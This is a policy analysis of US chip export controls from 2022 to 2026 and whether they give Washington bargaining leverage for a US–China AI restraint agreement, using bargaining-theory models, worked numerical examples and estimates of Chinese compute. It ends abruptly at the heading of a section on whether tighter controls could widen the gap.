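# Chip export controls as bargaining leverage for a US–China AI agreement

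## What the controls restrict and what the leverage argument claims

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and the machines that make them. US officials introduced these export controls, rules that ban or require a license for the sale of listed goods and technology abroad, as a national-security measure. Some defenders now give a further reason for keeping them. The two countries may one day want a mutual restraint deal, in which both governments limit some AI development or use, with terms ranging from a ban on one use to a joint pause. These defenders argue that the controls give Washington bargaining power for such a deal and part of the means to check that both sides comply. Critics think the pressure makes a deal less likely.

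### Chips and computing power

Developers train a modern AI model by feeding it huge quantities of text, images or other data and gradually adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Nearly all of this work is multiplying and adding large tables of numbers. An AI chip does thousands of these calculations at once, while an ordinary processor does a few. The computing power that AI chips supply is usually called compute.

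The export controls depend on the fact that training the most advanced models requires large clusters of advanced chips, as Arnold & Porter explained in *Commerce Department Imposes Sweeping Global Restrictions On AI Technologies* (2025). Meta reported that training Llama 3.1 405B, a model it released in July 2024, took about 31 million hours of computing on the H100, a chip Nvidia introduced in 2022. A single H100 would have needed roughly 3,500 years. Meta linked more than 16,000 of them, and at that scale the same work takes under three months. Companies also need chips after training, to run the finished model for users.

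Few firms can supply them. Nvidia, in California, designs most of the AI chips sold outside China, and its main rivals are also American. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures nearly all of the most advanced ones. TSMC buys its most important machines from ASML, a Dutch company that is the only maker of the equipment that prints the finest patterns onto silicon. It buys other machines from Japanese and American suppliers.

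US law applies to the designers because they are American companies. It covers much of the rest through the foreign direct product rule, under which the United States claims jurisdiction over goods that foreign factories make with American technology, software or tools. A chip that never enters the United States can therefore need an American licence. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces these rules. Commerce cited the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 for the latest of them, according to Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). US control is limited, especially over chipmaking equipment. ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026) reports that some senators want a law to compel allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to match US restrictions, which suggests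 that the United States cannot restrict this equipment effectively alone.

### The rules from 2022 to 2025

BIS issued the first package of controls on 7 October 2022. The package covered advanced chips, computers that contain them, and items for supercomputers and chip manufacturing, according to BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions for the Chinese market whose slower links between chips kept them under the limits.

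A year later BIS closed that route by replacing the link-speed test with one based on total processing performance (TPP). TPP is roughly the number of operations a chip can do each second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. A chip falls under the strictest control at a TPP of 4,800, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Imposes Sweeping New Rule Restricting Exports Of AI Chips* (2025), or at 1,600 if its performance density (TPP divided by chip area) reaches 5.92. The density test covers small, efficient chips that a buyer could combine in large numbers. An H100 does about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 990 × 16, or a little under 16,000, more than three times the 4,800 limit.

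BIS tightened the limits on chipmaking equipment at the same time, in *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023). It also began to require licences for advanced chips bound for the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, and confirmed this in May 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). In December 2024 it added controls on chipmaking equipment, software, and high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor in an AI chip, and claimed jurisdiction over more goods made abroad, according to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024).

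The Biden administration's last and widest chip export rule was BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. Published on 15 January 2025, it would have required a licence for advanced chips going anywhere in the world. It largely exempted eighteen allies, shut out Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, and capped purchases by everyone else. It also covered the weights of the most advanced unpublished AI models. Industry and allied governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It promised a replacement but did not produce one for eighteen months. In the meantime it loosened one limit. Under BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*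 (2026), officials consider sales to China of chips below 21,000 TPP, including Nvidia's H200, case by case.

### The November 2026 rule on remote access

None of these rules clearly covered remote access, or renting computing power from chips in another country without importing them. A Chinese company that could not buy an H100 could pay a data centre in Malaysia for time on one. BIS had itself advised that its regulations did not cover the service of providing computing capacity, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand began to rank regularly among the top ten importers of AI chips, far out of proportion to the size of their economies, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Smuggling into China probably explains some of those imports, but renting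 was easier and looked legal.

BIS responded on 16 November 2026 with an interim final rule, which took effect on 19 November while still open to public comment. Under BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a seller needs a licence to ship advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the seller knows that the centre will supply "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. The embargoed countries include China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

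"Significant" appears to mean more than 12 million aggregate TPP, the sum of the TPP of all the chips to which such companies have access. The Vanguard USA (2026) relays a conversion by the news site TechCrunch into about 750 H100 or H200 chips, and the arithmetic is simple:

12,000,000 TPP ÷ 16,000 TPP per chip = 750 chips

VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* puts the same limit at about 330 of Nvidia's "more advanced chips", which implies about 36,000 TPP each and fits the B200, the generation after the H100. The allowance is small, since training Llama 3.1 405B on 750 H100s would take nearly five years. The Diffusion Rule would have let a single buyer import 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025), though that figure counted chips shipped to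 a buyer, while the new one counts computing power supplied to Chinese and other listed customers.

BIS adds up the access that all such customers receive at one data centre, or across "linked" centres that share work as a single pool. An operator that had no part in importing the chips still needs a licence if it later starts to serve such customers above the threshold. An operator that was already serving them above the threshold before the rule has 90 days to get a licence. If a data centre cannot or will not tell its supplier enough about its customers, BIS presumes that the supplier knew of the forbidden use. Officials review licence applications case by case, and the rule exempts computing power that serves only commercial recommender systems, such as those that rank goods for an online shop.

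Separately, BIS now requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. Buyers with American parent companies are exempt if their suppliers file monthly reports. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists a licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates, which does not appear in BIS's own summary of the rule.

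The same document formally withdraws the Diffusion Rule, including its country tiers and its control on model weights. BIS notes that the rule "has never been enforced". According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), BIS kept the worldwide foreign direct product rule for advanced chips, so it still claims authority over foreign-made hardware.

The new rule's legal basis is uncertain. BIS had earlier backed a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would have given it explicit power over cloud services, but Congress has not enacted it. WilmerHale takes this as a sign that BIS may lack authority for parts of the new rule. If a court agreed, Washington would lose the controls on rented chips and could no longer trade them for concessions.

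### What officials said the controls were for

The official reasons for the controls have been military and technological. BIS described the 2022 and 2023 rules as a limit on China's ability to buy or make chips "critical for military advantage". The December 2024 package had the wider stated aim of delaying China's development of advanced AI and impairing its home chip industry, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* (2024). In the November 2026 rule, BIS warns of weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage, theft of algorithms and disinformation, and predicts that the restrictions will undermine Chinese companies' ability to train advanced models on American chips. BIS (2026) announced the rule as a way to stop firms from getting round the limits on physical shipments. John Moolenaar, chair of the House committee on China,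 welcomed it as protection for "America's lead in the AI race" in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026).

A future AI agreement is not among these purposes. Relations with Beijing appear instead as a reason to go slowly. On the day BIS released the rule, President Trump suggested that his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, may have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China, ETV Bharat reported. Megaspeed is a Singapore-based company that US authorities suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. The leverage argument therefore describes a possible use of the controls, and its defenders cannot appeal to the stated intentions of the people who wrote them. The argument could still hold, because a government can bargain with a measure it adopted for other reasons. But officials who call a restriction vital to national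 security will find it awkward to offer it up later.

### The leverage argument

In this debate, leverage is the ability to get better terms because the other side would do worse than you without a deal, or expects to. A party's outside option is what it expects to get without an agreement. The leverage argument makes four claims, each of which could be false.

1. The controls preserve a compute lead, a gap between the computing power available to US developers and that available to Chinese developers, for as long as it would take to negotiate. Smuggling, licensed sales or China's own chip factories might close the gap first.
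2. The lead worsens China's outside option. For this to hold, Chinese leaders must believe that having less compute will cost them something they care about, and that they cannot simply wait until they catch up.
3. Washington can trade on the lead. A president has to be able to offer relief, and to deliver it over objections in Congress, without having already spent it in some unrelated trade quarrel. Beijing has to believe that the relief would last.
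4. The controls build the means to check a deal. Enforcement produces records: suppliers must now know who uses the data centres they sell to, and the monthly reports on the five countries give the buyer's parent company, the product, its TPP and the quantity. Such records say little about chips that China makes for itself, and China may refuse any system of checks that grew out of American enforcement.

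The bargaining argument needs all three of its claims to be true. A lead gives Washington no leverage if Beijing does not mind it or if Washington cannot bargain it away. If there is a 70 per cent chance that the lead is preserved, and a 70 per cent chance that each of the next two claims is true given the one before it, the chance that all three are true is about 34 per cent. The claim about checking does not depend on these three, because records of where chips are could help the two governments check an agreement even if they began negotiating for other reasons.

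Critics answer that the pressure convinces Beijing that Washington wants dominance rather than mutual safety, making Chinese leaders less willing to sign any agreement. They add that it speeds China's shift to domestic chips, which would eventually remove the US lead and much of Washington's knowledge of where the chips are.

Former officials and policy researchers argue on both sides. Many supporters of the controls back them for the military reasons that BIS gives and would keep them even if they never led to an agreement. The leverage argument matters most to people who mainly fear that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, because many of them think only an agreement between the two governments could slow development. They disagree about the controls. Some think that Beijing will accept limits only if it expects to lose an unrestrained race, and that chips are the only ingredient of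 AI that outsiders can count. Others fear that a policy of holding China back makes the race unrestrained and erodes the trust that any inspection system would need.

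## How a compute lead could change the terms of a deal

People who defend the controls and also want an agreement argue that Beijing will agree to pause only if the alternative is a race it is losing. One defender, who works on export-control policy, compares chips to weapons, which a country would be foolish to give up first in the hope of getting an arms treaty afterwards. If Washington let Chinese developers have as much compute as American ones before any talks, Beijing would be well placed to race and have little reason to stop. The same defender thinks the controls have already done most of their diplomatic damage, so easing them now would give up the advantage and win back little trust. Critics doubt this last point, because a government that drops a hostile measure is usually easier to trust than one that keeps it.

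A 2026 opinion piece in Townhall applies similar reasoning to the first US–China talks on AI, held in Geneva in May 2024, and blames their failure on a lack of leverage. But the controls were nineteen months old by then, so either they had not yet hurt China enough to matter, or something besides leverage was missing.

### The case for maximum pressure

Chris McGuire makes the fullest version of the argument in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. He wrote it shortly before President Trump met Xi Jinping in Beijing in May 2026. McGuire ran US–China AI policy at the National Security Council under President Biden and was previously the State Department's lead expert on arms control with Russia.

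He thinks the two governments share at least one interest, since neither wants a terrorist group to use an AI model to build a biological weapon, but he doubts this is enough. In his view, Chinese leaders worry far more about falling further behind the United States, and they treat safety talks as a way to get American technology. As long as they think they can catch up and do not fear punishment for cheating, he expects no agreement that would really constrain them.

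He compares three ways to change this:

- **Loosen the controls.** China catches up, and Washington has to hope that Beijing both keeps its promises and does not use its new AI systems against the United States.
- **Tighten the controls.** Washington closes every loophole and widens the gap as far as it can, while holding narrow talks on safety. He calls this "maximum pressure".
- **Keep the present policy and wait.** Some disaster, an AI counterpart to the Cuban Missile Crisis, eventually frightens Beijing into serious talks.

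He favors pressure because he thinks loosening controls depends on Chinese goodwill and waiting depends on a catastrophe. In his account, Chinese companies would first lose the American chips that they now buy, rent or smuggle, and the American tools that help them make their own. The US lead would then grow, by his estimate from eight months to eighteen or twenty-four. Chinese leaders would come to see American AI as a grave threat to their security, so even modest limits on it would become worth bargaining for. After signing a deal, they would comply for fear that a much stronger United States would catch them cheating and retaliate.

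McGuire accepts that China "would have little leverage in these negotiations". He also wants the talks to cover only safety, not export controls. The policy worker who made the arms-treaty comparison, by contrast, counts the controls among the things Washington would give up in the treaty. Under McGuire's proposal, the controls would stay, and China would get some US restraint in return for its own. He says little about why the United States would agree to that with a two-year lead.

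In November 2026, Washington did something like what he recommends when it issued the remote-access rule hours before Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent left for Asia to discuss the risks of advanced AI. The timing strengthened Bessent's position, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (2026). The article also reports that the president had repeatedly avoided confronting Xi over AI, and maximum pressure would require a president willing to confront him.

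### Outside options and the range of possible deals

Thomas Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) describes negotiations with a range of outcomes in which "any point is better for both sides than no agreement at all". Each side's outside option, meaning what it would get without a deal, sets one end of the range, since neither side will accept less. Within the range, what one side gains the other loses, and the result depends on what each thinks the other will accept.

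James Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, used the idea to ask why countries ever fight. Suppose two countries are dividing $100. Either can go to war instead, which costs each side $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole $100. War is worth $50 − $20 = $30 to each. Both sides do better with any split that gives each more than $30, so in whole dollars each side's share can be anywhere from $31 to $69.

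If one country becomes stronger, so that it would win 70 per cent of the time, war is worth $50 to it and $10 to its rival. The range for the stronger country then runs from $50 to $90, so it can demand more. The range is still $40 wide, because its width is the sum of what the two sides would lose by fighting. In Fearon's notation, the range runs from *p* − *c*A to *p* + *c*B, where *p* is country A's chance of winning and the *c* terms are each side's costs of war. Changing *p* moves the range but doesn't change its width.

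### A worked example

A race to build very powerful AI resembles war in Fearon's model if racing is dangerous for both sides. The numbers below are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones. The winner of the race gains 100. Racing carries a 20 per cent chance of a catastrophe in which each side loses 100 and nobody wins, and a deal lowers that chance to 5 per cent. If there is no catastrophe, the US wins the race with probability *p*. Under a deal, it gets a share *s* of the gains. The US might receive its share as a larger allowance of compute, a better chance of building the system first when the deal ends, or trade concessions on something else.

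The expected results are:

- Racing gives the United States 80*p* − 20 and China 80(1 − *p*) − 20.
- A deal gives the United States 95*s* − 5 and China 95(1 − *s*) − 5.

The 80 is the prize multiplied by the 80 per cent chance that the race ends safely, and the 20 is each side's expected loss from catastrophe. Together the two sides expect 40 from racing and 85 from a deal, so a deal gives them a joint gain of 45. Since *p* cancels out of both sums, this gain is the same whichever side is ahead. It comes entirely from the lower risk of catastrophe, which adds 15 to the expected value of the prize and cuts each side's expected loss by 15.

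A US lead therefore affects only how the two sides divide the gain. When *p* is 0.5, each side expects 20 from racing. The United States will accept any share of at least 26 per cent, and China will accept any US share up to 74 per cent. If the controls raise *p* to 0.7, the United States expects 36 from racing and China expects 4, and the range of US shares that both will accept rises to between 43 and 91 per cent. This gives the United States leverage over the split, but in this example a deal was already possible without the controls.

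An equal deal gives each side 42.5. Racing gives the United States 80*p* − 20, which is more than 42.5 when *p* is above about 0.78. Above that point, the United States refuses equal terms because of its lead.

### A China that sees no extra danger in racing

The leverage argument is stronger if the two governments disagree about the danger. Suppose Chinese leaders think the chance of a catastrophe is 5 per cent with or without a deal, while American leaders still believe the figures above. By Beijing's estimate, racing gives China 95(1 − *p*) − 5, and a deal gives it 95(1 − *s*) − 5. China gains from a deal only if its share is larger than its chance of winning the race. It will accept an equal deal only if *p* is 0.5 or more, meaning that it thinks its chance of winning is at most even.

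This is the argument's strongest case. At *p* = 0.4, China expects 52 from racing, so it rejects an equal deal worth 42.5. If controls raise *p* to 0.7, China expects only 23.5 from racing and accepts. The United States also accepts, because it sees the danger of racing and expects only 36 from it. If China feared the race as much as the United States does, it would accept an equal deal at any *p* above 0.22, so raising *p* from 0.4 to 0.7 would not change its decision.

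| US chance of winning (*p*) | Smallest US share Washington accepts | Largest US share Beijing accepts if it sees a 20% danger | Largest US share Beijing accepts if it sees no extra danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 9% | 57% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 26% | 74% | 50% |
| 0.7 | 43% | 91% | 70% |
| 0.8 | 52% | 99% | 80% |
| 0.9 | 60% | 100% | 90% |

An equal deal is possible when 50 per cent lies between the smallest share Washington would accept and the largest share Beijing would concede. If Beijing sees no extra danger, that is true only when *p* is between 0.5 and 0.78. A compute lead helps within that range but hurts above it.

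Analysts disagree about how closely China fits this case. McGuire describes leaders who care more about catching up than about shared risks, which fits it fairly well. Kendra Schaefer, who studies Chinese technology policy at the consultancy Trivium, says in the Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It* that Beijing takes AI risk seriously but rejects the premise that its own progress is the problem. A government with that view might see real value in slowing American laboratories but very little in slowing its own, which would probably place it between the two right-hand columns of the table.

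Beliefs about who is winning matter as much as the true odds. Fearon showed that the bargaining range can vanish if both sides are optimistic. In his $100 example, two countries that are each certain of victory both value war at $80, so no split of the $100 can satisfy them. The same can happen in the AI example. Suppose Washington puts *p* at 0.7 and Beijing, confident in its engineers, puts it at 0.4. If Beijing also sees no extra danger in racing, it will accept a US share of at most 40 per cent, while Washington insists on at least 43 per cent, so there is no deal.

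Sharing information may not solve this. Fearon argued that governments in a dispute have reason to misstate their strength to get better terms, so neither side can rely on what the other says. Chinese officials gain from exaggerating how good their home-made chips are, and American officials from exaggerating how much the controls hurt. The controls produce leverage only to the extent that Beijing believes they work.

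### Why a larger lead may rule out an equal deal

Critics of the controls object that the example allows shares no Chinese leader would accept. They expect that either the race will probably continue, perhaps with a few agreed rules such as a ban on autonomous weapons, or both governments will accept the same ceiling on AI capabilities. They think a deal that leaves China with weaker AI than the United States is much less likely, because Chinese leaders would be no more willing than American leaders to accept a subordinate position. China was behind in nearly every technology in 1990 and now leads in several, so its leaders have grounds for thinking they can catch up again. The official history of the People's Republic also presents the century before 1949 as a time when foreign powers exploited a technologically backward China.

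If the critics are right, the only deal available is an equal one, which requires the United States to give up its lead. American developers would have to either stop until Chinese developers catch up or cut back to the Chinese level. The bigger the lead, the more Washington gives up and the harder the deal is to defend at home. In the worked example, an equal deal leaves the United States 6.5 better off than racing when *p* is 0.7, but 9.5 worse off when *p* is 0.9. The lead that McGuire wants could therefore be large enough to persuade Beijing to negotiate, but also large enough to make Washington reject an equal deal.

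Schelling gives a reason to take the Chinese refusal seriously even if it is partly a pose. He argued that strength often doesn't help in bargaining, and that a party can gain by limiting its own options. In his example, a buyer values a house at $20,000 but wants it for $16,000, so he makes a binding bet with a third person that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would cost him more than the house is worth to him, and if the seller can see the bet, the seller has to take $16,000 or lose the sale. Chinese leaders have done something like this by promising their public that the country will never again be technologically inferior.

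American leaders can also limit their own ability to make concessions. Schelling noted that a US president is harder to pressure in a negotiation when Congress has fixed the president's position by law. He also warned that if both sides bind themselves, talks may fail because neither can move, even though a deal would have suited both.

A strict demand for equality may still leave room for a deal that favors Washington. Fearon doubted that many international disputes are truly indivisible, because governments can pay each other or link one issue to another. The two countries could accept the same ceiling on AI while China made concessions on trade. Washington would then get more than half of the total gain without a treaty that gave China an inferior status. Fearon thought domestic politics was the usual obstacle to such bargains, and it could easily be one here.

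In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), the law professor Peter Salib draws on both sides. He agrees that China will not sign a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and he concludes that the United States must be ready to threaten "throttling" to get a mutual one. His proposal avoids the objection about subordination, but it works only if Washington prefers equal limits to a race against a throttled China. That preference becomes less obvious as the throttling gets stronger.

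### Deals that freeze the lead

Some models give the opposite result for the leader. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model a leader and a laggard who each choose to race toward superintelligence or to pause. In their model, racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe but improves a country's chance of winning. They examine how bad a catastrophe must be, relative to the value of winning safely, before a country would rather pause alongside a pausing rival than race ahead of it.

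In their formula, that threshold rises with the rival's strength. In their case of winner-takes-all stakes and little doubt about the technology, two equal countries will each pause if a catastrophe would be about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win would be good. If instead one country would win four times out of five, that leader would join a mutual pause even at a ratio of 0.04, while the laggard would hold out until the ratio reached about 3.1. The leader will pause while the laggard keeps racing only if the ratio is at least about 2.9, and below that both race. Only between 2.9 and 3.1 does the leader pause while the laggard races, an outcome they call "Subversion".

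In this model, the leader readily joins a mutual pause because it gains safety without changing either side's odds of winning. In the worked example, this means setting the US share equal to the US chance of winning (*s* = *p*). The table below shows how much better off each side is under each kind of deal than if it raced, assuming both see the 20 per cent danger.

| | *p* = 0.5 | *p* = 0.7 | *p* = 0.9 |
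|---|---|---|---|
| Deal that freezes the lead: US gain | 22.5 | 25.5 | 28.5 |
| Deal that freezes the lead: China's gain | 22.5 | 19.5 | 16.5 |
| Equal deal: US gain | 22.5 | 6.5 | −9.5 |
| Equal deal: China's gain | 22.5 | 38.5 | 54.5 |

A larger US lead makes China less willing to accept a deal that freezes the lead, and the United States less willing to accept one that removes it. This is a problem for the strongest case for leverage, because if China sees no extra danger in racing, it gains nothing from a deal that freezes the lead, however far behind it is. To win China over in that case, Washington has to build a lead and then give much of it away in the treaty. The policy worker's arms-treaty comparison allows for that, but McGuire's plan makes it much harder by keeping export controls off the agenda.

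### Whether a lead helps a deal to last

Even after signing, each side will be tempted to resume work in secret. The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, modelled a pause between a leader and a follower that is six months behind. He took several inputs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and presents his results as illustrations.

In Gan's model, a compute lead makes a pause easier to keep. If the follower cheats, the leader has to notice and respond before the follower catches up. Catching up takes twelve months, longer than the six-month gap suggests, because the follower makes much of its progress by absorbing the leader's methods and has less to absorb as the gap closes. A follower with as much compute as the leader would need only 4.4 months. At the model's baseline monitoring cost, no agreement between the two sides could then begin, though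 one could if monitoring cost half as much.

The safeguard also weakens over time. Both countries keep adding compute during the pause, so a country that starts cheating later catches up faster. With Gan's baseline figures, the agreement is no longer worth policing after about nineteen months.

But Gan also finds the effect that Roussel and colleagues describe. The deal he models leaves each side with the share of control it could expect from an open race, so a weaker follower has less to gain from signing. When the leader's expected share rises from 50 to 55 per cent, the agreement holds for about eleven months instead of nineteen. At 60 per cent it holds for less than three months. A compute lead therefore gives the leader more time to catch cheating, but it also gives the follower more reason to cheat. Which effect is larger depends on how much the extra compute changes the follower's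 speed and how much it changes each side's chance of winning, which Gan varies separately.

In the model, chip restrictions also delay the follower less than secrecy does. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity, Gan's rough stand-in for hardware controls, adds 1.3 months to the time it needs to catch up. Halving the rate at which it absorbs the leader's methods adds 2.9 months.

Fearon's work on shifting power points to another problem with maximum pressure. A country that expects to be much stronger next year cannot make a binding promise today not to use that strength to demand new terms. Its rival can foresee this, and may prefer a damaging fight now to the peace it would have to accept later. McGuire wants Beijing to see a "wide and rapidly expanding" gap. A wide gap improves Washington's terms, but if it is still growing, Beijing has reason to doubt that those terms would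 last. This would be less of a problem if the lead had stopped growing or if a treaty stopped its growth. Fearon noted that a rising country can sometimes reassure its rival by giving up some of the sources of its new strength, which here could mean access to chips.

### How dangerous each government thinks the race is

The choice between the leverage argument and the critics' objection depends heavily on how much danger each government sees in racing. Keep the worked example, hold the risk under a deal at 5 per cent, and suppose both governments agree on the risk of racing:

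- If both put it at 10 per cent, an equal deal suits both only when *p* is between about 0.42 and 0.58.
- If both put it at 20 per cent, the band widens to between 0.22 and 0.78.
- If both put it at 29 per cent or more, either government would take an equal deal even if it were certain to win the race.

If US leaders are worried enough about the race, they can accept equal terms however large their lead, which makes the critics' objection much weaker. Leaders who see little danger will refuse equal terms once the US is even modestly ahead, and tighter controls then make an equal deal less likely. The leverage argument works best when American leaders are worried about the race, Chinese leaders are not, and the US lead is moderate.

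Recent events do not look much like that combination. According to the Trivium China Podcast, Washington and Beijing both rejected a call in September 2026 by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI developer Anthropic, for US laboratories to slow down. Governments may think differently in private, or after an accident, but there is little public sign so far that American leaders fear the race enough to give up a large lead.

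Greater fear would also make cheating harder to deter. In Gan's model, the penalty for cheating is that the other side starts racing again. If he sets the chance of catastrophe in a race at 80 per cent, the figure his model produces for an unrestrained race, the leader would rather keep waiting than restart, even after it catches the follower cheating. The threat is then not credible, and no amount of monitoring deters cheating until about six months of safety research have made a race less dangerous. If he lowers the risk to 28 per cent, the threat is credible from the first day, but the deal is worth so much less that it lasts only a few days at his baseline monitoring cost. McGuire's plan relies on Beijing fearing American reprisals, but an American government worried enough to sign away a large lead might also be too worried to carry them out.

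## How large the compute lead is and how long it may last

Those calculations all assume an American lead in compute. To give Washington leverage, the lead has to be large, last until the two governments negotiate, and affect what each country's AI models can do. There is strong evidence that the lead in chips is large. But Chinese models seem to trail American ones by months, a smaller gap than the difference in chips would suggest.

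### How much compute China has

McGuire estimates that China will produce about 2 per cent as much AI computing power in 2026 as American firms. He doesn't show how he got that figure, but he made a similar calculation a few months earlier in *China's AI Chip Deficit*. There he multiplied the number of chips that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, might make by the TPP of each chip, and compared the total with Nvidia's. A million Huawei chips in 2026 would supply just under 3 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia's chips, and two million about 4 per cent. The 2 per cent figure is probably lower because it compares China with all American firms, including Google and Amazon, which design their own chips.

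Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing power, reached a similar answer by estimating how much memory Huawei can get for its chips. It expects Huawei to make 1.5 million chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. To compare them, it converts both totals to H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that would have the same computing power on paper:

- Huawei: 1.5 million chips × 0.59 = about 880,000
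- Nvidia: 5.9 million chips × 3.9 = about 23 million

Huawei makes about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, and each is roughly a seventh as powerful, so the total computing power it produces is less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's. Epoch AI puts the highest plausible share at 6 per cent and adds that Huawei's real performance is probably worse, because its software is less mature.

These ratios change little across estimates of how many chips Huawei makes. For 2025, the Trump administration estimated 200,000 and the research firm SemiAnalysis about 800,000, according to AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (2026). Epoch AI now thinks Huawei made about 800,000, the number McGuire used in his aggressive scenario. He put Huawei's output in that scenario at only 5 per cent of Nvidia's.

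DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology publisher and research firm, expects Chinese suppliers to ship 2.1 million high-end chips in 2026, about 13 per cent of the global market. Its estimate is much higher than the others because DIGITIMES counts every chip equally, regardless of computing power.

Chinese developers also use chips bought legally from Nvidia, smuggled chips, and chips rented abroad. The table gives rough estimates in H100-equivalents, based on data up to about the end of 2025.

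| Source of compute | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Made in China or legally imported | about 1.2 million |
| Smuggled into China | 660,000 (likely range 290,000 to 1.6 million) |
| Rented abroad | 670,000 to 9 million |

The smuggling estimate comes from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), and the figure for made and imported chips follows from numbers in the same report. Epoch AI combined two estimates, one based on indictments and press reports about chips leaving the legal supply chain, and the other on reports about sellers in China. The known cases add up to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, but some of those chips may never have reached China, and nobody knows how many cases the authorities missed. Epoch AI allowed for a detection rate of 10 to 80 per cent, which explains much of the estimate's wide range.

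Trade records also suggest large-scale smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

We know much less about rented compute. The blog post *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives only a lower and an upper bound, because cloud companies don't publish how much they rent to Chinese customers. At the lower bound, rented compute would add about a third to the compute inside China. At the upper bound, it would be almost five times the compute inside China, and the US lead would be much smaller. BIS aimed its November 2026 rule at rented compute.

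Without rented compute, the estimates agree fairly well:

- Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). This leaves out smuggled chips. Adding them raises the share to about 8 or 9 per cent.
- Epoch AI used customs records to estimate in October 2026 that 72 per cent of the compute sold since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, a ratio of about 7 to 1.
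- AI Frontiers put the American advantage at between 9 to 1 and 12 to 1, and Christian Chung, in *A Playbook for Winning the AI Race*, put it at about 10 to 1.

OpenAI alone had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI, nearly as many as the table shows in all of China.

### How far behind Chinese models are

McGuire's figure of eight months is the largest of three estimates. Epoch AI estimates that open models, whose weights anyone can download, trail the best models by about four months. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, puts the gap on cyber tasks at four to seven months.

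These estimates differ partly because they measure different things. McGuire gives a single figure for all of China and no method. Many leading Chinese models are open, but so are some American ones, so the lag of open models is only a rough guide to China's. The cyber figure covers one skill, and a model can be closer to the best in one skill than in others. Outside testers can also test only what companies let them. The real gap is larger than measured if American companies use stronger models internally before releasing them, or if Chinese developers tune their models to do well on familiar tests.

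All three gaps are smaller than one would expect from the difference in compute. McGuire reports that the compute used to train leading models has grown about 4.2 times a year since 2018. At that rate, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute should be about 19 months behind, because compute takes that long to grow tenfold. An eight-month gap would mean the leader has only 2.6 times as much compute, and a four-month gap 1.6 times as much.

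Chinese developers may be closer to American ones than their chip supply alone would explain, either because they rent more compute than anyone has counted or because they learn from American work. McGuire accuses them of distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Distillation can bring a model close to the stronger one with much less compute.

National totals can also mislead, because most compute doesn't go into training the most advanced models. A country with a small total can still concentrate enough chips to train one. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) describes a data centre in Inner Mongolia, possibly used by TikTok's parent company ByteDance, with the equivalent of 123,000 H100s, more than seven times what Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B. The data centre could have the equivalent of 388,000 by late 2027.

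Such sites are still small by American standards. Huawei's centre at Horinger, also in Inner Mongolia, has about 81,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). This is about 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre.

### Whether tighter controls could widen the gap to two years

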